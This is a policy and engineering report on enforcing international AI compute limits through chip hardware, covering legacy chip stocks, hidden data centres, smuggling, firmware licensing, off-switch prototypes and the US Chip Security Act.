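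These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Inspectors would probably find fewer physical chips, since many newer chips count as more than one H100.

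The estimate of a million is also very uncertain, because Epoch works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and has no list of serial numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch discovered in April that it had forgotten to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". The error had made that category about a million H100-equivalents too large, which is as much as the whole estimate of unaccounted-for chips.

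A census of most of the stock looks feasible. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Aarne and Petrie expect a census based on chip makers' records and export paperwork could reach very high coverage fairly easily.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had catalogued the facilities that house about 15% of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same percentage for 13 large American sites, which held 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026, the catalogue covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The earlier 15% therefore mostly reflected how far Epoch's researchers had got, and did not mean that owners were hiding the rest.

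### Why small sites escape detection

Cooling equipment most clearly distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the building could be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside such a small building would stand out in a satellite image.

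A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of about 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

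Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cold stores. A data centre drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, would be hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers. An owner could also generate power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out if a state is actively hiding it.

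Sites of this size could exceed a fairly low compute limit. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 36 days, and 1,000 would take about a year.

### How long legacy chips stay useful

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in enforcement hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace legacy chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding the hardware to all the leading designs would take the first one to four years. That range is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, though according to some of their sources a major change takes three years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier.

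Those last two figures match two medians in a study of chip lifespans by Epoch AI. For each chip design, Epoch measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. The median was 2.7 years across all the designs and 3.9 years for the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards. Epoch considers the newer designs a better guide to the future. With only the newer designs' median, Petrie and Aarne's total would be 4.9 to 7.9 years.

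Petrie and Aarne also count from the launch of the new generation, whereas Epoch counts from the earlier release of the old chip. If the last legacy design came out a year before the first one with enforcement hardware, it would stop being used to train frontier models about a year earlier than Petrie and Aarne estimate. However, Epoch left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still be using it. Some of the longest-lived recent chips may therefore be missing from Epoch's medians.

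The growth of the industry gives another way to estimate the turnover. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose that this continues and that from some date every new chip has the enforcement hardware. If G is the yearly growth factor and no chips retire, the legacy share of all AI computing power after t years is

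1/Gᵗ

With G = 2.5, the share falls to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. With G = 1.5, it is still 30% after three years. Petrie and Aarne also note that slower growth would lengthen their estimate.

The share of legacy chips can fall even if their number doesn't. In this example, all 20 million H100-equivalents would still exist after three years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, and its counts leave out Nvidia chips sold before 2022. Chips also remain useful for smaller projects after frontier developers stop using them. When Epoch AI looked at a broader set of notable models, at least one design from the V100 onwards was still in use 6.5 years after its release, although the median was only 2.1 years.

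### Why old chips become more dangerous

MIRI's draft treaty estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so the same chips can train increasingly capable models.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and somebody has 1,000 unregistered H100s. The table shows how long training would take for different start dates, beginning with today.

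| Start of training | Computing needed | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 months |
| In three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as compute limits fall, because inspectors will need to find smaller and smaller sites. A lower limit can cover a site that has added no chips, and satellites would probably miss a small site.

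Meanwhile, the same 1,000 chips would fall far behind what leading developers use. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, which would make those runs about 125 times larger after three years. Over time, legacy chips therefore matter less to an agreement about the most advanced models, but more to one meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as help with designing a pathogen.

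### Missing chips

Large numbers of chips already disappear from legitimate channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide because public allegations, many of them unproven, account for just under 300,000, and Epoch had to guess how much smuggling nobody has detected.

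It can be hard to establish what happened to chips that are unaccounted for. According to press reports that Epoch cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. There is no public explanation for the gap of some 50,000. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a much smaller amount in customs records. It identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, and considers this almost certainly an understatement.

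A state that had signed an agreement could move chips to a secret data centre and pass them off as such losses. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem, and point out that the excuse is plausible only if some chips really do go missing. If 1% of a state's million chips normally disappeared each year, it could hide 10,000 without attracting much attention, but if the normal rate were 0.01%, it could hide only 100. Measures against ordinary theft therefore also make it harder for governments to cheat.

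Refusing new licences to the chips reported missing would eventually stop them, even if the state was lying about them, but it would only partly restore other states' confidence. Those states would still need proof that nobody is issuing licences in secret. They would also have to trust the enclosures of chips that no inspector can visit, and whoever holds those chips has unlimited time to break in.

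Even before its licence runs out, a stolen chip that enforces the rulebook blocks forbidden work unless someone breaks its protections. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, the thief could use the chip for anything.

### Registering, retrofitting or retiring legacy chips

Aarne and Petrie would begin with the census and register even fairly weak data centre chips. Keeping a register is cheap and would make it much easier to extend controls later if those chips proved more dangerous than expected. Inspectors would then visit sites to check that nobody was gathering legacy chips into large clusters. If this oversight worked badly, states could lower the permitted cluster size.

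States could also recall some of the chips and retrofit them. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare expansion slot or replacing the card that connects the chip to the network. This would be faster than waiting for new designs, but an owner might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip.

Retirement is the most reliable remedy and the most expensive. The draft treaty implies a 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, so buying back a million would cost $31 billion. Older chips would be cheaper, but their owners would also want compensation for lost work. Buying back the entire stock seems infeasible, so retirement makes most sense for chips near the end of their working lives or those that inspectors find at undeclared sites.

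No census would be complete. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments could press companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could rule out a secret government data centre. They hope to reduce unaccounted-for computing power to the level of marginal sources such as consumer chips. A million H100-equivalents is still far above that level. If they were all in one place, which is very unlikely, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

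The number of hidden legacy chips does not have to grow, though. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if states track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. That search would have to succeed, because any site it missed could keep running for as long as its chips lasted.

### Exempting consumer graphics cards

Gaming graphics cards are another source of unregulated computing power. Aarne and Petrie say Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data centre chips, and are arguably better value. They still think an agreement could probably exempt these cards.

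Aarne and Petrie mainly argue that a company or state training a frontier model on gaming cards would have to buy a large share of all those in existence, and that larger purchases would be more obvious. Inspectors could ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. Criminals could still get enough cards to run or adjust a small model, but Aarne and Petrie expect the most powerful models to stay out of their reach if enforcement hardware protects those models' files.

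Regulating the cards would also achieve little, because states could not realistically recall the ones people already own. A rule for new cards would burden gamers and still leave criminals with plenty of old ones. Aarne and Petrie instead suggest a small tax on cards that have fast networking or can run any program. This would give makers a reason to sell most customers something closer to a games console.

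The exemption's weak point is again the falling cost of training. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a model that is very powerful for its time across a large number of home computers, but they do not make that claim about a model that was at the frontier five years earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, but warn that training on these cards is becoming easier with faster hardware and methods that need less communication between chips. The exemption is therefore reasonable for an agreement about frontier models, but states would have to review it if they wanted to keep older abilities scarce.

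### When a maker ends support

Chips with enforcement hardware will also become outdated. Suppose a maker's last firmware for a chip is version 12, and a year after its release the approvers lower the compute limit from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in version 13. The old chips still work but cannot get the new version.

If firmware expires, unsupported chips lock when version 12 runs out, unless the approvers extend it. If the scheme uses licences, the authority can either raise the minimum version to 13 for every chip, which makes working equipment unusable, or exempt the unsupported chips and keep them on the old minimum. The maker may prefer the first option, since owners would then have to buy replacements. How long the maker must keep supplying updates is a matter for law.

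The right choice depends on how many of the chips one owner can combine. Suppose each chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A university with 500 of them would need about eight years to reach even the new limit, so leaving them on the old rules would do little harm, while locking them would deprive a laboratory of its equipment. A company with 50,000 could pass the new limit in a month and reach the old one in under eight months, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the new rule.

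A flaw in version 12 would make exceptions riskier, because it might remove the limit altogether and the maker would not fix it. If the guarantee processor's firmware is open source, another company could write the fix and ask the approvers to sign it. This would not help with flaws in the AI chip's own firmware, which is usually secret.

The maker could also prepare for the end of support by having version 12 block the chips from working in large groups. The university could then keep its 500 chips running, and the company would have to replace its 50,000 or split them up. Version 12 would have to include the restriction from the start, and the approvers would have to make every owner install that version before the older ones expired.

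## Engineering evidence: what chips already sold can enforce

Legacy chips would be much less of a problem if their makers could add enforcement through an ordinary firmware update. In 2024, Petrie argued that this might be possible for operating licences. In the best case, chips already sold could receive them within 12 months. Chips with stronger hardware protection could follow in two to four years and use the same licence format, so the licensing authority would not have to start again.

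Petrie's argument relied on Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Code authentication is the signature check in secure boot. Key revocation lets a maker cancel a signing key, for example after the key is stolen, so that chips reject any firmware signed with it. Petrie inferred that the H100 must also have some secure memory, because rollback protection has to store the oldest permitted version number somewhere.

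He could not tell how much of that memory was free to record used licences. If too little was free, the chip could instead request permission with a new random number at every start-up, which would complicate the system.

The programming looked fairly easy by comparison. A licensed chip only has to count clock cycles and stop when its allowance runs out. Petrie thought this was probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limit Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of work.

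Most rules in a rulebook would be more like the mining limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of firmware that blocks training spread across more than 16 chips. It also considers requiring an authority to approve each workload in advance, but estimates that this would take two to five years to develop and be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware. Firmware on current chips is therefore better suited to enforcing updates than to enforcing the rules they contain.

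### The first update needs the owner's cooperation

The firmware on today's H100s does not require a licence, so an owner can keep using the chip without ever installing the version that does. Outside pressure is therefore needed to get owners to install it. Once an owner has installed it and raised the stored version number, rollback protection prevents a return to the older firmware, and the chip can enforce every later update itself.

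Petrie suggested that governments could require the update by law, or give easier export approval only to customers who had updated. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. An attestation would prove that an owner had complied. For new chips, the factory could install the firmware and raise the number before sale.

### The maker's signature

Current chips also give their maker more power than international rules could safely allow. In Petrie's design, the licensing authority's public key is part of the firmware file, and the chip accepts that key because the maker has signed the file. The maker could also sign a file that contains a different key or omits the licence check.

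This may be acceptable for American export controls, where one government supervises a few companies. But if Washington and Beijing both had to approve a rulebook, Nvidia could release its chips from the rules without either government's signature, and the American government might be able to force it to. Petrie also warns that someone could steal the maker's signing key or persuade an employee to add a back door.

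The approvers would also struggle to check what they were signing. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditing firmware on a proprietary chip may be harder than auditing a dedicated guarantee processor, whose design could be public.

O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders. Chip makers did not build these features to restrain owners, but under a rulebook the user may be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how well existing secure boot would protect a licensing scheme. Physical attacks remain possible on all current chips and on the proposed designs.

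### Three levels of hardware

Firmware's one real advantage is that it can access much more of the chip than outside equipment can. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small programmable processors, and one of their jobs gives them access to everything on the chip, including its memory controllers.

A retrofitted guarantee processor could make up for some of this if the data had to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour replacing the network card, which carries the traffic between servers. The swap is practical, since Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems. The module that manages the server would be easier to replace, but the main data does not flow through it, and an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

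Their plan for a system of this kind has four parts: an enclosure that shows tampering, the processor itself, a log of the computations, and software that checks the log against the rules. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 52 to 92 person-years of work, not counting the work of combining them. They put the budget at $10 million to $100 million.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small authorisation blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential piece of logic, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari considers that transistor budget tight once designers add the necessary protections, but blocks twice as large would still take up only about 1%.

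| Option | Can it go on chips already sold? | Estimated development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing firmware | Yes, if the owner installs it | Up to 12 months in the best case | Depends on the maker's signature and existing security |
| Added guarantee processor | Yes, if it fits the server | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | An owner may be able to separate it from the AI chip |
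| Authorisation blocks | No | 18 months to 4 years, using CNAS's estimate for on-chip mechanisms | Must be part of a new chip design |

The last estimate covers only development. CNAS allowed another four years for the new chips to spread, so if a project started now, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Feasibility ratings and prototypes

Ansari's April 2026 review grades 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table shows the grades that matter most for a chip-enforced rulebook.

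| Grade | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection; rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term | Attestation using existing commercial features; chip registers; location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; flexHEG; off-switches; licences enforced by hardware; attestation that can withstand a state |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic control of training runs; limits on networking built into the chip |

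The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are among the least mature. Ansari graded maturity from published sources and chose the more cautious grade when the sources disagreed, so a company with an unpublished prototype could be further ahead than the table shows.

Attestation appears twice because its difficulty depends on the opponent. Nvidia already sells it to cloud customers as part of confidential computing, which shields their work from the cloud company. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that an early version worked within a single server but not yet across several. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so inspectors would need attestation that works across many servers. It would also have to withstand an owner with a state's resources.

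No chip maker is publicly known to have released the licensing firmware that Petrie described in 2024. Researchers have instead built separate parts of an enforcement system. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail from outside. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that uses the security keys in existing processors to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. These tools can provide evidence about past work but cannot make an owner install an update.

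*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes an off-switch that comes closer to enforcement. Forzani, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote the circuit for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and tested it as circuit code, before any chip was manufactured. The circuit accepted genuine 64-byte commands, rejected repeated ones, and switched the computing off and on correctly. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Forzani estimates that the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

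This is good evidence that the circuit can be small and fast. But the switch acts on a command from a trusted monitor, and an owner avoiding an update could try to block that command. The switch would be more useful in a data centre whose owner wants to be able to stop a dangerous AI system.

Other work addresses tampering. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presented tests of a mechanism that destroys a GPU when someone interferes with it. A recruitment post by jonathan h describes sealed enclosures that the company TamperSec is developing for AI hardware. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes verification equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes in the draft.

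### Nvidia's mining limit

Nvidia has already tried to restrict a use of its chips that many owners wanted. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that halved its own speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. The limit relied on signature checks of the card's drivers (the software a computer uses to control the card) and of its built-in start-up code.

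Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining with the GeForce RTX 3060 failed within weeks because of the company's own mistake. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. Cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. According to the Japanese site PC Watch, quoted in XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, anyone could get round the limit without modifying the driver or the start-up code.

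Withdrawing the driver achieved little, because people had already copied it and it had no expiry date. Smith expected Windows users to be able to mine with it indefinitely. But the driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred, and some of its other checks still worked.

Nvidia later restored the limit in driver version 466.27 and made new RTX 3060 cards require that version or a newer one, according to XDA Developers' *NVIDIA’s new GeForce drivers reinstate Ethereum cryptocurrency mining limit*. This kept the limit in place on new cards, but owners of earlier ones had no reason to replace a driver that let them earn more from mining.

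A signature proves who released a file, but not that the file does what its maker intended. If driver 470.05 had expired after 90 days, the mistake would have lasted until about mid-June. Requiring several governments to sign a rulebook would give each of them a chance to test the file before signing, which could help catch mistakes if they did test it.

Nvidia's corrected driver, 466.27, came out after the faulty 470.05 but had a lower number because Nvidia was developing two series of drivers at once. A chip that required version 466.27 or higher would therefore have accepted the faulty driver. To prevent this, makers would need a separate security number that rises with every fix, or a list of versions that chips must reject.

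### Faster discovery of flaws

An unintended flaw has the same effect as Nvidia's mistake if a chip's owner finds it before the fix becomes compulsory. AI is making such flaws much easier to find. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the increase.

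Chip firmware is far smaller than Microsoft's range of products, so the same numbers won't apply, but even a modest rise would matter for update deadlines. Suppose a maker fixes six serious flaws a year, one every two months, and owners learn how to exploit each flaw when its fix comes out. If owners had 30 days to install each fix, a chip could be exploitable for up to half the year. If they had 90 days, the next fix would come out before the deadline for the last one, so the chip could be exploitable all year.

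Faster discovery also helps the makers, who can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. They can also use formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have done this for the security code on some of its chips' small processors. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove every component secure under all relevant conditions, but see value in doing so for the most critical ones. A small licence check is a much better candidate for formal verification than a set of rules that depend on interpreting complicated workloads.

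### Signature methods that makers cannot replace

Some weaknesses are in the mathematics behind the signatures, so better code can't remove them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

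They did not name the affected methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI chip relies on one. A company can usually replace the cryptography in its software, but a chip's cryptography may be built into the hardware. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if such a built-in method becomes obsolete, the hardware needs replacing.

The harm from a broken signature method depends on which signatures use it. If operating licences use it and the firmware checks them, the maker can release firmware that uses a new method. If the firmware's own signature uses it, an owner who could forge that signature could install a version with no rules and a very high version number. The forged firmware could ignore expiry dates and minimum versions, and revoking the key would not help if the new key used the same broken method. A weakness in the chip's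 attestation signatures would let someone forge reports that the chip was up to date.

States would have to treat chips with forgeable firmware signatures much like legacy chips. Adding a guarantee processor might make the rules enforceable on some of them. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design controls the data going into and out of the AI chip, and does not depend on the chip's internal operation being trustworthy. They recommend quantum-resistant signatures for the guarantee processor's own updates.

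The authorisation blocks in Petrie's 2025 design are especially exposed if a signature method is broken, because their public keys are part of the wiring and no update can change them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends giving different blocks different signature methods, some of them quantum-resistant. If someone broke the method used by half of 10,000 blocks, the other 5,000 would still stop the chip.

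Some blocks could work without cryptography. Each would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and every monthly licence would have to supply 50 of those bits, chosen at random by the block. After about 100 licences, an owner who had kept them all would know at most half the secret. To forge the next licence, the owner would still have to guess about 25 bits, which could take up to 2²⁵ (roughly 34 million) attempts. With a forced delay of one second per attempt, trying every combination would take about a year for each block.

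## Laws and disputes: what chip makers and owners can be made to do

Engineers can build a chip that requires new firmware, but they can't guarantee that anyone will write it. They also can't force updates on an owner who has never installed a version that expires. In both cases a government would have to give an order and be able to punish anyone who ignored it.

| Who has the duty | What they would have to do | Who could compel them | Possible sanctions |
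|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Build in the mechanism, write fixes and keep supplying them | The country where the maker is based, and countries where it sells chips | Fines, refusal of export licences, loss of a market |
| Owners | Install each version by its deadline | The country where the chips are, the exporting country, and the maker by contract | Fines, loss of warranty, no further chips |
| States | Apply both duties at home, including to their own agencies | The other signatories | Trade restrictions, suspension from the agreement, retaliation |

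### Duties of makers

Building in the mechanism is the easiest duty to enforce, because a regulator can test a chip before it goes on sale. The United States has strong leverage over Nvidia, an American company that needs licences to export its most advanced chips. The Congressional Budget Office noted in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for Congress, that applicants have no presumption of approval. For budget purposes, it therefore doesn't count extra conditions for getting or keeping a licence as a new mandate on business. Congress could probably impose an update obligation through these licences, by letting Nvidia export a chip only if it promised to supply firmware for it. If Nvidia broke the promise, it could lose later licences.

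Countries that make no AI chips can still set conditions for selling them. This works for the European Union, whose market few makers would want to give up, but a small country that tried it alone might get no chips.

Making a company write fixes is harder. A court can fine a maker for leaving a flaw open, but the fine doesn't close the flaw, and a bankrupt maker can neither pay nor write code. A treaty could require makers to deposit their source code and design documents with a trusted body, which could then hire other engineers to write the fixes. Someone would also need to sign those engineers' code.

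Makers may also do only the minimum required. Petrie points out that they would want to develop the mechanism cheaply and minimise disruption to customers, so he recommends review by independent auditors and security researchers. He would also keep makers out of decisions about operating licences, because a company might approve a customer just to avoid bad publicity. Makers could still deliver approved licences from their existing servers.

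### Duties of owners

A government can order data centres on its territory to install an update, and can fine or close those that refuse. The law matters most for chips already sold, because their firmware never expires.

If a government can't order the update, it has to rely on the milder incentives Petrie proposed: the warranty and easier approval for future chip purchases. He wanted owners who updated to keep a "presumption of approval" for their next order. The Congressional Budget Office found no such presumption in current law, so the government would have to create one before it could threaten to remove it.

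The approval lever would work well on a cloud company that buys every new generation of chips, but it would have no effect on an owner who has finished buying or can't buy American chips anyway. Congress is considering a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Under such a ban, the United States could influence Chinese owners through future sales only by offering exceptions. Petrie mentions a similar bargain, in which makers that add licensing to their chips may sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

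The threat of losing the warranty puts less pressure on owners. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips worth $31,000 each, and 2% of them fail every year. Losing the warranty would cost the owner about $6 million a year, on equipment worth $310 million. That might persuade an ordinary company to comply, but it would hardly deter a state that wanted to do a forbidden training run. The threat also stops working when the warranty ends, and the chips may last for years after that.

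Makers can also impose conditions by contract, as Nvidia plans to do by requiring cloud companies outside the United States to use its location tool. A maker could require firmware updates the same way, as long as its customers still needed something from it.

### Duties of states

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws against the banned activities on its territory. If a member doesn't comply, the others can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. A similar clause in an AI agreement could require every signatory to pass a law making chip firmware updates compulsory. But no court can reliably force a powerful state to apply a treaty at home. Taking a case to the United Nations would also have little force against the United States or China, because both can veto action by the Security Council.

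States would find it hardest to apply the duties to themselves. A civilian regulator can fine a cloud company for running outdated firmware after the update deadline, but it probably can't inspect or fine its own country's military data centres. Product laws often exempt military equipment, so extending those laws would not be enough. The agreement would have to cover military chips explicitly and have someone with a security clearance check them.

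### What the US Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, is the closest thing to a law on what exported AI chips must contain. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025 and offered a detailed later version in June 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed details since then.

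The June version covers advanced chips on certain American export-control lists, and computers that contain them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes central processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. It also excludes gaming cards, as Aarne and Petrie's proposed exemption would. The duties apply to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, but not to factories that only manufacture other companies' designs.

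Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether the chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Despite the name, it doesn't have to be part of the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- regular audits or stocktakes at the customer's site;
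- regular statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips;
- location checks that use signed replies from the chip;
- other methods that give enough confidence.

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. An exporter might therefore comply without changing any firmware.

The bill would have little effect on chips already abroad. A chip that reached a Malaysian data centre in 2025 would need no mechanism as long as it stayed there with the same owner. The requirement would apply if the owner sent it to Singapore, and probably if the owner sold it to another Malaysian company. Commerce could still check who has the chips that left the United States earlier and where they are, and could keep a register of them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for making the register optional, because a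 register could later help to verify a treaty. The bill does not direct Commerce to apply any of these rules to chips inside the United States.

It also doesn't require anyone to supply or install firmware updates. Commerce could require companies to report when, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. That might lead a company to install a fix, but only for the mechanism itself. Commerce could later require better mechanisms, but only when a chip is exported or transferred. A chip exported in 2028 could keep its original mechanism for the rest of its life, even if Commerce required a better one for new exports in 2030.

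If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to recommend mechanisms and until the end of 2027 to require them. It would then have until the end of 2028 to assess improvements, and up to two more years to make them compulsory. Rehman notes that the 2025 bill set the first requirement at 180 days, and guesses that pressure from industry lengthened the deadline. If Commerce used all the time allowed, a rulebook with a three-month update lifetime would go through about 16 versions over the four years.

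Breaking the bill's rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate offenders. Enforcement would be modest, though. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Transformer describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, as "extremely constrained".

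Two of the bill's provisions would conflict with international rules enforced through chips. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. Under an international agreement, other states would treat such a waiver as a breach. The bill also does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Firmware that expires and locks the chip would clearly hinder its functions. The wording doesn't forbid Commerce to require such firmware under other powers, but it shows that the sponsors didn't want the bill to mandate off-switches.

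### From the House committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. In the committee's statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill drew on technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry.

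Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that by mid-July senators planned to include it in a package of changes to their version, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the Blackwell ban, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. It also notes significant opposition from the technology industry. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the supporters needed.

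Negotiators released the combined defence bill late on 8 December with all three measures in it. As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill that day, before final votes in both chambers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Techkoll cites Bloomberg as expecting Congress to pass the export controls within days.

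### The industry's objections and Foster's account

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' main American trade group, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warned that rushing to add complex and costly features could undermine global trust in American chips. In a letter to the committee, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with the industry and NIST, the American standards agency, before mandating it.

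The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia itself had called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already worked on H100s. It also called the industry's position a catch-22, because the trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before any law required it, but opposed the deployment that could provide it.

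Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could meet the bill's location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

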